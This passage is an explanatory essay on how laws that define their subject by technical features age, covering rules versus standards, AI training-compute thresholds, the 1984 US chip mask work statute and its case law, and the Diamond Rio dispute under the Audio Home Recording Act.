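# Laws that define their subject by technical features, and how they age: from chip mask works to AI compute thresholds

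## What a technical-feature definition is and why lawmakers choose one

A technical-feature definition sets what a law covers by how a thing is built, how it was made, or a technical measurement of it. US law, for example, has protected the three-dimensional layout pattern of a semiconductor chip, called a "mask work", since 1984. Export controls have applied to computers above a stated speed. Several recent laws impose duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. In each case, an official can establish whether the law applies by examining the object or the records of its production, and nobody has to prove that the object has caused or will cause harm.

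Most laws do not depend on technology in this way. As the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. New weapons do not make the law of murder outdated, because it defines the crime by an act and its result. A technical-feature definition is less durable, and lawmakers accept this mainly because the alternatives are harder to administer.

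### A measurable feature in place of the harm

Lawmakers usually define a law's subject by a technical feature when officials cannot observe a harm directly, or can observe it only when it is too late. Officials can, however, measure some feature x that tends to accompany the harm, so the law sets a limit t and applies to everything for which x exceeds t. The feature is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm or power that lawmakers want to control. Because x and the harm never coincide completely, the law covers some things that pose no problem (over-inclusion) and misses some that do (under-inclusion).

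A 1959 US aviation rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial aircraft has the same structure. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), supposes that the policy behind such a rule is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. No examiner can measure this for an individual pilot, but anyone can check a date of birth. Age is not a technical feature, but the logic is the same as for a chip or a computer, and the errors are easier to picture. The table below applies that logic to an invented population of 1,000 pilots, 30 of whom are unsafe.

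| Rule | Unsafe, grounded | Safe, grounded (over-inclusion) | Unsafe, still flying (under-inclusion) | Safe, still flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire at 55 | 24 | 226 | 6 | 744 |
| Retire at 60 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 890 |
| Retire at 65 | 8 | 12 | 22 | 958 |
| Retire at 60, a generation later | 4 | 96 | 10 | 890 |

With a limit of 60, four out of five grounded pilots are safe, and a third of the unsafe pilots keep flying. Lowering the limit to 55 grounds 4 more unsafe pilots and 146 more safe ones. Raising it to 65 lets 68 more safe pilots keep flying, along with 12 more unsafe ones. Moving t reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so lawmakers would need a better x to reduce both. The last row shows the result if medicine improves and only 4 of the 100 older pilots are still unsafe. In that case, 96% of the pilots grounded by the same rule are safe.

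### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss the choice of such definitions as a choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is set in advance ("no driving above 50 km/h"), while a standard's content stays open until a judge or official applies it to something that has already happened ("drive at a reasonable speed"). A definition with a number in it is an extreme form of rule.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicators who later judge their conduct. A rule therefore becomes cheaper overall once it has been applied in enough cases for the savings to exceed the extra cost of creating it. If a rule costs $1 million more to draft and saves $20,000 per case, it breaks even after 50 cases. Technological change can prevent this by forcing lawmakers to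 revise the rule too often. If the rule needs a new study and a new vote after every 30 cases, at the same extra cost each time, it saves only $600,000 between revisions and never recovers the $1 million.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires, whereas the content of a standard is determined only after they have acted. For a chip exporter or an AI developer about to make a large investment, this advance notice may well matter more than any saving in legal fees.

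Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is settled from how complex that content is. A law can settle everything in advance and still be very detailed, so a rule need not be over-inclusive. Over-inclusion comes largely from choosing a simple rule. Diver's drafts of the pilot rule show how complicated a detailed one can become. One draft grounds every pilot at 60. Another grounds any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The most elaborate uses tables to list every disqualifying combination of experience, hours in the air, age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other values.

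Diver judges these drafts by transparency (whether the words have a well-defined and accepted meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them to a concrete situation without excessive effort) and congruence (whether the results match the underlying policy). The age limit is highly transparent but poorly congruent. The "unreasonable risk" draft looks congruent on paper, but different officials will read it differently. The tables may sort pilots correctly but are hard to use. Mixed drafts have similar problems. An exception for robust sixty-year-olds requires a definition of robustness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

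The practical case for precise rules is strong where violations are easy to hide, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because a clear limit makes evasion harder to excuse and quicker to prove. Precise rules also help agencies with heavy caseloads, and they restrain officials, since an inspector who may only check a number has little room for favouritism. Diver observes that inspectors and police officers who work far from their supervisors are notoriously hard to control, so regimes with large, dispersed enforcement staffs, such as workplace safety and taxation, tend towards very transparent rules.

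These savings must be weighed against the cost of misclassifying cases, which can be high. The same quantity of a pollutant, for example, can do very different damage in different streams, and Diver expects rational policymakers to prefer flexible or intricate formulas in such situations. The savings may also be smaller than promised, because arbitrary limits provoke requests for exceptions, and processing them can consume much of what the agency saved by avoiding case-by-case judgement. A rulemaker can amend a rule that fits badly, but amendment is itself costly, and society bears the losses in the meantime. This problem is especially important for technologies that change every year or two.

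The argument for AI thresholds is similar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the total number of operations used in training as a first filter for regulators. Developers can estimate this number before they train a model, calculating it takes little effort, and outsiders such as the companies that supply the computers can verify it. Heim and Koessler concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Direct estimates of risk would be better, but they are much harder to produce and hardly available when a regulator first has to decide which models deserve attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy".

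### Technology-neutral law and its critics

A common response is that statutes should not name technologies. By the early 2000s this idea, known as technology neutrality, had become a policy slogan. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, started with the many government policies that had adopted it and examined it as one of several "one-liners" in the regulation of information and communication technology (ICT). Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that its supporters used the term in different senses and questioned whether neutral drafting achieves what legislators want.

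Bennett Moses (2007) separates two of these senses in *Recurring Dilemmas*. Neutrality can mean that a law does not discriminate between existing technologies that serve the same purpose. It can also mean that a law is "future-proof", meaning it will keep working when unknown technologies arrive. Careful drafting can often prevent discrimination but cannot guarantee that a law is future-proof, and a hypothetical law on car brakes shows why.

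Suppose a statute requires every car to have ABS, a particular anti-lock braking technology. This is a technical-feature definition, and it excludes other brakes that stop a car equally well. The legislature can fix this by requiring instead that a car stop from speed x within y metres on a road covered by z millimetres of water, which treats all known brakes equally. But a manufacturer might then build a car with mediocre brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, or one whose radar warns of obstacles much earlier. Such a car may protect life just as well, but it would fail the test. The drafters can choose a more general goal, for instance that no harmful collision with a stationary object may occur under stated conditions, but someone can again imagine a vehicle that the wording treats badly. The most general rule would require everyone to act so as to preserve human life. New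 inventions would never make that rule outdated, but it would not lead any manufacturer to change a car's design.

Bennett Moses concludes that drafters who want durable law should choose the most general goal that still lets the law work in practice, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to deal with the problems that remain. How general that goal can be depends on what people can measure. The US Radio Act of 1927 allocated frequencies because separate frequencies were then the only technical means of preventing interference, so a more neutral statute would not have worked. Bennett Moses's later article, *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), is about the problems with "technology" as a regulatory target.

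Lawmakers also have positive reasons to be specific. Technologies may differ in ways that matter. Bennett Moses considers it arguable, for example, that the law should restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited e-mails, because the costs differ. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that small firms may prefer a named component to a performance target, because they know how to install the component but may have to guess which equipment would meet the target. Some technology-neutral regulations therefore list examples of technologies that comply. Politics also influences the choice, but scholars disagree on whether it leads to vague or specific wording. Diver expects large legislative bodies to settle on vague wording, because members whose values differ can agree on it more easily. Bennett Moses thinks a narrow, technology-specific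 provision may sometimes be the only compromise available to lawmakers with different goals.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has defended technology-specific laws most openly, in *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A technology-neutral wiretapping statute takes the balance that legislators struck between police powers and privacy for the telephone and extends it to every later device. If the statute names the device instead, it loses its effect when people abandon that device, and the legislature has to decide afresh. In later work on privacy, Ohm (2025) adds that narrowly focused laws may attract less of the corporate lobbying that has weakened broader proposals. However, there may be no effective law between the disappearance of the old device and the passage of a new statute, and nothing compels a legislature to act quickly.

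*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects future-proofing altogether. It argues that the law should not chase new developments, because technology forecasts are too unreliable and early intervention is too prone to biased enforcement and capture by industry. This is a serious objection to hasty statutes, but it is less helpful where existing law does not cover the harm, because waiting then also harms people.

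### Four ways in which a definition ages

The harm may disappear while the regulated activity continues. From the 1940s on, engineers developed techniques such as spread spectrum that let several transmitters share a band of frequencies without interference. Exclusive rights in a frequency therefore lost much of the justification they had in 1927, and regulators have since opened more and more spectrum to shared use. Some scholars still defend private ownership of spectrum, but they need other arguments. In the pilot table, this kind of ageing is the increase from 80 to 96 safe pilots on the ground.

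The harm a law addresses may also persist after products stop fitting the law's definition. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then involved digital tapes. Copying later moved largely to the internet, which the Act does not cover. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal the Act, but it no longer achieves its purpose, and only further legislation could. Bennett Moses names the US chip statute of 1984 as another law that has become less important than its drafters expected.

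A legal definition may accidentally cover new products. When railways began to carry goods, they came under the existing law of common carriers. That law normally required delivery to the customer's premises, which a railway could hardly provide. "Common carrier" is a functional category rather than a technical one, but technical definitions can have the same problem. For example, a park that bans vehicles because of their noise and fumes will also exclude a future vehicle that produces neither.

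Numerical limits can also age because growth or efficiency overtakes the number. Suppose a law sets a limit on computer performance, and ordinary products today reach one sixty-fourth of it. If their performance quadruples every year, they will reach the limit in three years, and a law written for exceptional machines will then cover everyday ones. Meanwhile, if engineers halve the performance needed for a given dangerous result every year, a result that needs four times the limit today will need only the limit itself in two years, and soon afterwards products below the limit will achieve it. Both trends can happen at once, so the same limit can become too low to exclude ordinary products and too high to cover dangerous ones.

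A technical definition can fit its subject badly from the day the law takes effect. Lawmakers often knowingly accept errors for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise, and sometimes they simply choose badly. The pilot rule, for example, grounded 80 safe pilots on its first day, so later developments can't explain those errors. A reasonable way to distinguish original errors from ageing is to apply the definition to the things that existed when the law took effect. Errors found there are part of the original design, and only those that appear later count as ageing. Better drafting might have prevented an original error, but dealing with ageing requires some way to change the law later.

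Bennett Moses draws a parallel distinction for unclear words. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of "vehicle", which plainly includes a car but may or may not include roller skates. A thoughtful drafter can settle the matter by listing what counts. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann raised a deeper problem, which is that something can always arise that no list anticipated. A lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", but the word became ambiguous when in vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to bear the child.

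### Training compute and related AI terms

The AI models that compute-based laws address each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. Most of a language model's training has traditionally been pre-training, in which the model processes huge quantities of text and learns to predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one). Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

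Training compute is the total number of operations that this process requires. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A computer's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

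For pre-training, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This would take about 32,000 A100 processors one week at their rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

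The formula does not capture everything a developer does. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which takes additional operations. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, but that estimate is a poor guide to developers who have since invested heavily in reinforcement learning.

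Using a trained model is called inference. Inference doesn't correct the model's parameters, so it needs only about two operations per parameter for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the model described above takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 30 billion such answers would use as much compute as training did. A model can also produce many more tokens to work through a problem before it answers, which raises inference compute but not training compute.

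Distillation means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the smaller model has 10 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure for the larger model. This count excludes the operations used to train the stronger model, although much of what the smaller model can do may come from them.

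## Mask work protection: a right that survives but is little used

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip's layout the exclusive right to copy it for ten years. Congress passed the Act unanimously after chipmakers testified that rivals were tracing their products, and lawyers expected substantial litigation. The Act is still in force, but very few companies use it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2025* lists only seven mask work registrations among the 415,780 registrations the office made in the year to September 2025.

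### How companies copied chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon with patterned layers of metal, insulator and semiconductor that together form transistors and the wires between them. Engineers first draw the circuit as a diagram and then decide where to place each transistor and wire. In the early 1980s this layout stage involved a lot of trial and error, because a more compact layout fit more chips on each silicon wafer and so lowered the cost per chip.

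The finished layout goes onto a series of masks that serve as stencils. To pattern one layer, the manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, washes away the film that the light has not hardened, and etches the material this uncovers with acid. The House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), a report on the bill, describes eight to twelve such rounds for a typical chip, each with its own mask.

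Anyone who bought the chip could photograph or measure its top layer, etch that layer away, and repeat the process for each layer below. They could then make new masks from the measurements. The House Judiciary Committee estimated that duplicating a mask work took several months and cost less than $50,000, while developing a new chip could cost up to $100 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one includes far more than the masks, and a copier also needed a factory able to make the chip. Even so, a copier who avoided most of the development cost could charge much less.

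Some copies were so exact that they included the original's mistakes. Kasch (1993), in *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*, recounts that the Japanese company NEC produced a version of Intel's 8086 processor in 1980 with two unconnected transistors that Intel had left in the original after a last-minute repair. Mostek, an American memory maker, told Congress in 1979 that a competitor's copy of one of its chips reproduced small rectangles that served no purpose. American companies were losing memory sales to Japan at the time and blamed copying, although one legal commentator also credited the Japanese companies' better quality control.

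### Why copyright and patent law seemed not to apply

A patent requires an invention that is new, useful and not obvious. Chip layouts took thousands of hours to produce but were seldom inventive in this sense, and the circuits themselves were usually well known. Trade secret law also offered weak protection. Goldberg (1993) points out in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* that an owner can hardly keep a layout secret after sale, because a buyer can see it by inspecting the chip.

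US copyright law does not protect the design of a useful article, except for artistic features that can exist separately from its function. The Copyright Office would register a drawing of a chip's layout, but told applicants that in its opinion the registration did not cover the finished chip. In 1977 Intel tried to register the chips themselves. The Office refused, and Intel sued but dropped the case in 1978 when a member of Congress introduced a bill to add chip masks to copyright law.

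Chip makers disagreed about the next version of that bill at a 1979 hearing in San Jose. Intel and Mostek wanted protection. A witness from Fairchild feared that the bill would outlaw reverse engineering, the common practice of taking a rival's chip apart to learn how it works. National Semiconductor's witness doubted that an American law would deter copying abroad. The bill failed, and Congress took no meaningful action for three and a half years.

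By 1983 Intel had won over the Semiconductor Industry Association and its 57 members. The new bills still relied on copyright, and publishers and the Copyright Office objected. L. Ray Patterson, a law professor at Emory University, persuaded the House committee that copyright would lose its consistency if it covered purely functional objects. Congress therefore created a separate, *sui generis* ("of its own kind") right outside copyright law. This avoided distorting copyright, but it left courts with few precedents to follow, and no existing treaty clearly extended the right to other countries.

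### What the Act covers

Section 901 determines what the Act covers through two linked definitions, which appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*. A "semiconductor chip product" is the final or intermediate form of any product that meets both of these conditions:

- It has two or more layers of metallic, insulating or semiconductor material, placed on or removed from a piece of semiconductor material in a predetermined pattern.
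- Its intended purpose is to perform electronic circuitry functions.

A "mask work" is a series of related images that represent the three-dimensional pattern of those layers. Each image must have the pattern of the surface of one form of the chip. The images count "however fixed or encoded", so the layout can be stored in a computer file, and no physical mask is needed despite the name. However, the owner must embody the layout in an actual chip before the Act protects it.

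This definition is based on technical features but contains no number. A chip with a billion transistors meets it as easily as one with 100,000, so larger or faster chips cannot by themselves make the wording obsolete.

The layout must also be original. Designs that are commonplace in the industry do not qualify unless their combination as a whole is original. As in copyright law, protection does not cover an idea, a process or a method of operation.

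Protection begins when the owner registers the layout or first sells the chip commercially anywhere in the world, whichever comes first. It lasts ten years, plus the rest of that calendar year, but the owner loses it by failing to apply for registration within two years of the first commercial sale. A company that first sells a chip on 1 March 2020 must apply by 1 March 2022, and if it does, protection lasts until 31 December 2030. Once the company has a registration certificate, it can sue over copying that took place before registration.

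During the term, only the owner may reproduce the layout, or import or distribute chips that contain it. A successful plaintiff can recover its losses and the infringer's profits, or instead choose an award of up to $250,000 per mask work. Someone who unknowingly buys infringing chips owes nothing for units they resell before learning that the layout is protected, and a reasonable royalty for units they resell afterwards.

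### Reverse engineering and the infringement test

Congress wanted to stop tracing without stopping competitors from studying each other's products. Section 906 therefore lets a competitor reproduce a protected layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it. The competitor may then use the results in its own original layout and sell the resulting chip.

Courts have to separate this from copying. In an ordinary case, the owner must show that the second layout is substantially similar to the registered one, or to a material part of it. Combining two sources is no defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Explanatory Memorandum of the Senate Amendment to H.R. 6163, Title III* (1984) gives the example of a company that takes 75% of its layout from one chip and 25% from another.

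A defendant who relies on reverse engineering faces a more lenient test. According to the memorandum, a second chip with a partly similar layout does not infringe if it is not "substantially identical" to the original and its design took "significant toil and investment". Legislators expected real engineering to leave a "paper trail" of simulations, time records and other documents. An Intel lawyer told them that reverse engineering cost about a quarter as much as the original design.

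The words "substantially identical" can be read as protecting nearly every defendant who has a paper trail, except in obvious cases of copying, or as simply reflecting the fact that chips with the same function tend to look alike. Kasch prefers the second reading, under which a defendant with a weak paper trail is subject to the ordinary test of similarity. Congress left the courts to choose between the readings, and their choice largely determines how much the right is worth.

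### Brooktree and Altera

Courts have had few opportunities to interpret the Act. Kasch found only one dispute with published decisions in its first eight years, between Brooktree and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Brooktree made chips that turned digital graphics into signals for high-resolution screens. A ten-transistor memory cell, repeated more than 6,000 times, took up about 80% of the chips' area. AMD designed compatible chips, and Brooktree accused it of copying the cell.

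In 1988 a federal court refused to stop AMD's sales before trial. AMD had documents showing that it had worked for more than fifteen months and spent at least as much as Brooktree. Brooktree replied that the documents only proved AMD's incompetence, since much of the effort had apparently gone into dead ends. A jury later found that AMD had infringed Brooktree's mask works and several of its patents, and awarded Brooktree about $26 million.

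The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict in 1992. AMD argued that infringement required copying the entire chip, and nobody disputed that at least 20% of its chip was different. The court held that copying a material part, such as the core cell, was enough. It also held that a paper trail is evidence of independent work but does not prove that a layout is original. Because a jury had decided the facts and AMD had not challenged the instructions on reverse engineering, the ruling left the limits of that defence unclear.

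The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided the other leading case, *Altera v. Clear Logic*, in 2005. Altera sold programmable chips, which customers configured with its software. Clear Logic used customers' configuration files to make chips with the same functions permanently built in. It argued that the arrangement of groups of circuitry on Altera's chips was only an idea, which the Act does not protect. The court disagreed, because the arrangement was physically present in the chip and affected its performance. It also upheld Altera's claim that Clear Logic had induced customers to breach their software licences.

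Both plaintiffs therefore won even though neither defendant had traced an entire chip. The Act can cover partial copying and copying of a chip's overall arrangement, at least when a jury rejects the defendant's account of how it engineered its chip. These wins make it hard to attribute the scarcity of cases to plaintiffs always losing.

### How many companies register

Registration figures cover far more chips than lawsuits do. Mondaq's *Protecting Semiconductor Chip Design Under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984*, a law firm's client guide, gives annual counts for 2012 to 2021 that it attributes to Copyright Office reports. The U.S. Copyright Office recorded two mask work registrations in fiscal year 2024 and seven in 2025.

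| Year | Mask work registrations |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 203 |
| 2013 | 279 |
| 2014 | 84 |
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2016 | 25 |
| 2017 | 27 |
| 2018 | 156 |
| 2019 | 20 |
| 2020 | 0 |
| 2021 | 33 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 2 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 7 |

The law firm's guide, as it appears on JD Supra, counts 646 registrations between 2010 and 2022, but the yearly figures for 2012 to 2021 alone add up to 855, so either the total or some of the yearly figures must be wrong. The Copyright Office has also corrected its totals for all registrations in fiscal years 2016 to 2020 because of a reporting error, which is another reason to treat the individual years with caution.

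Even so, use is clearly low. AMD alone registered 191 mask works between 1990 and 2001, about 16 a year, more than the whole country registered in either 2024 or 2025. The jump to 156 registrations in 2018 may mean that a few companies file in large batches, so one company's change of policy could move the national figure.

Registration also costs only $150, which can hardly deter a company that spends millions designing a chip. Yet the Copyright Office took in just $1,050 from mask works in fiscal 2025. The Office lets companies that worry about disclosing their layouts redact trade secrets, and members of the public who inspect the deposited material may not copy it. Most companies apparently expect very little benefit from registering.

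### Similar laws abroad

The idea spread to other countries despite low use in the United States. The Act offered protection to foreign chip designers if their countries protected American ones, or were making progress towards doing so. Goldberg reports that nineteen countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had received interim protection on this basis by 1993. The European Community adopted Directive 87/54, which required member states to have laws on chip layouts in force by November 1987.

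A worldwide treaty was harder to agree on. The Washington Treaty of 1989 offered only eight years of protection and allowed broad compulsory licences, which let governments permit others to use a layout without its owner's consent. The United States, Japan and the European Community all declined to sign. Much of the treaty's content later became binding through TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, which took effect in 1995. TRIPS raised the minimum term to ten years and required royalties from innocent buyers who keep selling infringing stock after notice. Countries took on a lasting obligation to protect chip layouts when the American right had led to one published dispute.

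### Why the right is little used

Several explanations fit the low numbers, but each of them predicts something that researchers could check.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Exact copying became impractical | Copies disappear among dense chips but persist among simple ones, with or without a chip law |
| Products became obsolete before copies were ready | Copying and registration continue for chips that sell for many years |
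| Companies relied on other legal protection | Owners of copied layouts sue, but under patent, trade secret or contract law |
| The Act deterred copying | Copying falls for protected chips but not for unprotected ones of similar complexity |
| The reverse-engineering exception was too broad | Close copies remain on sale, and owners decide not to sue because of paper trails |
| The piracy model was weak from the start | Few chips on sale in 1984 had exact copies, or could have had them |

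The argument that the right is little used because of technical change is well documented. Each factory has its own design rules, which state how wide a line must be and how far apart neighbouring features must sit. A typical process of the period had more than 100 such rules. If the original factory can reliably print lines two microns apart and the copier's factory needs three microns between them, a traced mask will produce faulty chips. The copier then has to adjust the layout, check timing and power use, write new tests and improve production until enough chips work.

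These demands grew quickly. According to figures Kasch obtained from an equipment company, a standard memory chip of 1983 required 132 process steps and 7 masks, with features 2.5 microns across. By 1989–91 the equivalent chip required more than 450 steps and 20 masks, with features of 0.8 microns. Kasch concludes that tracing a layout without further engineering had become largely impossible. This explains the absence of lawsuits over exact copies quite well, but not the fall in registrations after 2013, since by that account tracing had ended some two decades earlier.

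Layout software reduced the labour that a copier could save by taking someone else's layout, because a competitor who has worked out the circuit can have a computer generate a new arrangement, which may well avoid infringement. But software also made analysis and adaptation cheaper. Goldberg reported in 1993 that specialist companies would strip a chip layer by layer for $10,000 to $30,000, and that one sold ready-made reports for under $2,000. Kasch warned that better design tools and increasingly similar factories might make copying easy again. If owners had seen copying return on a large scale, registrations should have risen, but they did not.

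Technical change also weakened the test for reverse engineering. The test treated toil and investment as a sign of honest design work, which worked as long as a pirate could simply trace a chip and start production. Once every copy required months of adjustment, even a competitor who contributed nothing new would accumulate a paper trail. Kasch calls this "barren copying". Goldberg noted that a company could also buy the documents from an analysis firm. He reports that people in the industry commonly blamed the reverse engineering exception for the lack of lawsuits, but acknowledges that this is hard to prove. The final ruling in *Brooktree* weakens the argument, because AMD lost despite an extensive paper trail. Still, one jury verdict may not have reassured other owners, especially when nobody could say how much a competitor had to change.

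Short product cycles are a less convincing explanation on their own. Early sales matter greatly because chip prices historically fell by 28 to 30% each time total output doubled. Memory capacity quadrupled about every three years, so a generation lasted roughly 36 months. According to testimony from 1983, straightforward copying took 3 to 5 months, which left a copier most of that period to sell the chip. Proper reverse engineering took 12 to 18 months, or a third to a half of the generation. Speed could therefore protect a designer only after exact copying had become harder, so this explanation depends on the previous one. It also applies poorly to chips for cars and industrial equipment, which manufacturers may sell for a decade or more.

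Companies had other forms of protection. Brooktree won on patents as well as mask works, and Altera also relied on its software licences. Intel's general counsel told Congress in 1979 that companies kept their manufacturing processes secret, although he added that competitors usually caught up within six months to two years. Intel's president, Andrew Grove, said at the same hearing that "moral companies" licensed designs to each other. But these protections don't cover everything that mask work rights do. A patent does not prevent someone from copying a circuit's layout if the circuit is old, and a licence binds only those who accept it. Owners can also combine a mask work claim with other claims, as Brooktree and Altera did, so the alternatives do not explain why so few owners pay $150 to register a mask work. A review of complaints about chip copying since 1984 would show whether plaintiffs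 had registered their layouts but chose not to use the registrations, or had never registered.

Deterrence is harder to assess, because a law that prevented all copying would produce no lawsuits. Grove predicted in 1979 that the certainty of protection would eliminate 90% of piracy. But if the threat of a lawsuit were still preventing copying, owners would probably preserve their right to sue, and most do not. If no one has applied to register a chip within two years of its first sale, a competitor can copy it without liability under the Act. The Act could still deter copying during those two years, because the owner can wait for a copy to appear, register and then sue. The low registration figures are therefore consistent with some deterrence in the first two years but very little afterwards.

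Researchers could use the Act's cut-off date to test whether the Act deterred copying. As the U.S. House of Representatives explained, the Act does not cover chips first sold commercially before 1 July 1983, while the owners of chips first sold after that date could obtain protection. Researchers could compare how often competitors copied similar chips first sold just before and just after the cut-off. If the Act deterred copying, competitors should have copied the older chips more often. If copying had instead become too difficult, it should have declined equally in both groups.

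Kasch goes further and argues that Congress misunderstood the problem from the start. Witnesses described piracy as photographing a chip and tracing the picture. Representatives of Fairchild and National Semiconductor warned in 1979 that differences between factories made copying a chip this way much harder than it sounded, but legislators did not pursue the point.

One of the two examples of piracy that Congress published may not have been piracy. Intel accused Toshiba of copying a memory chip that Intel had introduced in 1977. The chips had the same overall plan, but memory chips consist mostly of repeated cells, which leaves little choice of plan. Toshiba's chip was shorter in one direction only, so Toshiba had not just shrunk the original. Its transistors also seemed to run in columns where Intel's ran in rows, and it appeared to use a more advanced process with two layers of metal. Toshiba's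 chip came out a year and a half after Intel's, which was long enough for legitimate reverse engineering. Kasch based this comparison on composite photographs, with help from the manager of a Silicon Valley company, so it casts serious doubt on the accusation but does not disprove it.

Kasch thinks the other published example, a Soviet copy of an Intel memory chip from 1974, does look traced. So does NEC's copy of the 8086, which shows that a capable company could still duplicate a processor from 1978 two years after its release. The piracy that Congress heard about was thus real, at least for chips of the 1970s. It is less clear whether it was still common in late 1984, when the Act took effect. If exact copying had already become rare, Congress erred from the start by legislating for a problem that was nearly over. If simpler chips were still easy to trace, the Act fitted part of the market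 and lost its purpose as those chips disappeared. A layer-by-layer survey of chips on sale in 1984 could show which account is closer to the truth.

### The definition still describes most chips

All of these explanations could hold even if the definitions in section 901 still fit modern chips. Manufacturers still build processors and memory chips from patterned layers on silicon, and the chips still perform electronic functions. The House Judiciary Committee said it had drafted the bill flexibly "so as not to freeze into place existing technologies". For instance, the prohibition on copying covers "optical, electronic, or any other means", which includes writing a pattern onto a chip with an electron beam and without a mask. A company that designed a new processor today could very probably register its layout. If exact copying did become impractical, the Act has aged because the harm it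 targeted faded, even though the products still match the definition.

Goldberg nevertheless considered the definition too narrow. Manufacturers use masks to make flat-panel displays, recording heads and tiny motors, and these designs also take skill and are easy to copy from the finished product. Many of them fall outside the Act because they are not on semiconductor material or do not function as electronic circuits. Some of these gaps are better described as limits of the original Act than as effects of ageing, since the House committee deliberately excluded similar products such as magnetic films and printed circuit boards.

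Goldberg's example of a new type of transistor comes closer to showing the law ageing. In 1991 IBM researchers announced a fast transistor made from thin silicon deposited on an insulator. A chip built this way could do everything an ordinary chip does, yet its layers might not sit on "a piece of semiconductor material", as section 901 requires. The European directive mostly avoids this problem because it requires only that the product include a layer of semiconducting material. The gap in the American wording may be small in practice, because manufacturers commonly place the thin silicon layer and its insulating film on a thicker silicon wafer, which a court could accept as the required piece. Silicon grown directly on sapphire would be harder to fit within that wording.

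## Definitional drift: what courts do when products no longer match the words

Definitional drift occurs when courts or agencies change what a legal term covers by interpreting it, while the text stays the same. For example, a judge who accepted sapphire, an insulator, as "a piece of semiconductor material" would widen the 1984 chip statute.

Having courts reinterpret an ageing definition is the easiest way to update it, because it needs no new legislation, but it is unreliable. In four disputes over new technology, two American courts followed the existing wording, Britain's highest court went beyond the literal wording, and the European Union's highest court relied on a law's purpose to avoid widening an exemption.

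### A music player and the Audio Home Recording Act

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote with digital tapes in mind, required anyone who made or imported a "digital audio recording device" to pay royalties and install the Serial Copy Management System. The system reads and marks the copyright status of each recording so that people can copy an original but not the copies. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music, which its owner loaded as MP3 files from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, sued to stop sales because the Rio lacked the system, and also demanded royalties.

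Whether the Rio was a recording device depended on three nested definitions:

- A "digital audio recording device" is a consumer machine whose recording function is designed or marketed mainly to make "digital audio copied recordings" for private use.
- A "digital audio copied recording" is a digital reproduction of a "digital musical recording", made either directly from one or indirectly from a transmission.
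- A "digital musical recording" is a material object that contains "only sounds" and material incidental to them. Objects that also contain computer programs do not qualify.

The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, and a typical hard drive is full of programs. A federal appeals court therefore held in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999) that the Rio did not copy "digital musical recordings" and that the statute did not cover it. RIAA pointed out that someone could record a radio broadcast onto a computer and then move it to the Rio, which looked like indirect copying from a transmission. The court read "indirectly" as referring to devices that copy a recording from a transmission, and the Rio could not receive transmissions.

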